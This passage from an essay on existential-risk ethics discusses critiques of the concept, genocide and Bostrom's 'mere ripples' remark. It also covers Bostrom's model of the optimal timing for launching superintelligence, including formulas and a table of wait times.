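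Few people seem to share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and only some of those would care about the total. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the main transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that being unusual doesn't make a view wrong, but they worry that researchers with unusual values are gaining influence over decisions that affect everyone, and might recommend dangerous measures to protect a future that most people don't want.

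They propose separating the study of how extinction and collapse could happen from the question of how bad they would be, and involving the public in the second question. Much of the subject can be divided this way. For example, scientists can estimate how much soot a war would produce without making value judgements. But a permanent dictatorship counts as a catastrophe only if freedom or welfare matters, so a list of catastrophes made without value judgements would have to leave it out.

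A better answer is to define existential risk using values that nearly everyone shares. Almost all moral traditions condemn mass death and enslavement, but few condemn a contented society for failing to settle the galaxy. That definition would exclude peaceful stagnation but still include nuclear extinction, engineered plagues and permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that the concept is flawed, but the flaw affects borderline cases more than central ones.

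Their objection is a stronger argument against prioritising existential risks. Many traditions recognise duties to descendants and would regard extinction as a betrayal of them, but that doesn't mean they would put 10¹⁶ possible people ahead of the poor and sick who are alive today.

### Genocide and the "mere ripples"

*Endgame Philosophy* draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt in claiming that genocide isn't merely local because it changes humanity as a whole. She thought that totalitarian ideologies aimed at "the transformation of human nature itself" and used the concentration camps to test it.

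If that is right, genocide is relevant to existential risk even when it isn't an existential risk itself. A government that has learned to exterminate one people has the organisation, the obedient staff and the ideology to attempt more. The chapter criticises writers on existential risk for ignoring this history. It reports that a 2020 search found 7,166 papers on genocide in a database where Bostrom had once found fewer than 50 on human extinction. Research on how states come to murder their citizens is surely relevant to the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

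In the passage containing the phrase "mere ripples", Bostrom first calls such events tragic for the people affected, then says that the worst disasters of the past "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". This may be true as a proportion, since the Second World War killed fewer than one in a thousand of all the people who have ever lived. But a total that the Holocaust hardly changes is a poor measure of what matters. Bostrom later uses a graph of world population, on which the same events are barely visible, for a narrower purpose than the chapter suggests. He argues that even a visible dip in the population would not convey how bad it would be to lose the future.

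Comparing risks by expected lives saved has troubling results. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered perhaps 800,000 people in about a hundred days. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point would save a million lives in expectation, and so would be worth more than preventing that genocide. Nobody could ever check whether an action had achieved such a small cut, so an official who wanted to do nothing about a genocide could always claim to be working on something more important.

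Bostrom doesn't present maxipok as the whole of morality, which weakens the objection. Governments have duties to people alive now that don't depend on a sum over all future lives. Even in such a sum, certainty about present victims should count against guesses about the future. The complaint about callousness is therefore a reason to reject overwhelming priority for existential risks. Only the claim that genocide is more than a local harm is an objection to the concept of existential risk itself.

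### The cost of caution

Caution about existential risks can also lead to deaths by delaying technology that would have prevented them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and asks when the people now alive should want superintelligence. He compares them to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation when waiting is also dangerous.

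He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence worked, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

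That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In a second model people can wait while researchers make the system safer. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of a launch today, *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The table applies it to a starting risk of 20%.

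| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3% |
| 90% | 15 months | 1% |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and safety work is neither very slow nor very quick. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can test it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years before full deployment.

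The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another objection is that a launch would force the gamble on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Adding this reluctance to his model lengthens the waits before launch only slightly. He also notes that the old and sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

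The calculation behind the 97% deliberately leaves out everyone who might be born later, so the figure is not his overall recommendation. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors. A reply in a discussion of the paper, apparently also his, says he would not argue that leaving out future people is the correct moral view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which considers humanity as a whole, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

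How much priority existential risks should get depends heavily on whether future people count. Suppose superintelligence is delayed by one year and could have prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths in that year. If only living people matter, the delay is worth it when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ future lives matter too, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough.

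The second count would favour waiting centuries for a trivial gain in safety if waiting had no existential risks of its own. But a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen in the meantime, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban or require controls that become totalitarian. If these dangers add up to 0.1% a year, waiting improves humanity's prospects only while each year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1%. The two ways of counting would still disagree about a fifty-year delay that made AI slightly safer, but both would favour waiting a year if researchers could use it to halve a 20% risk.
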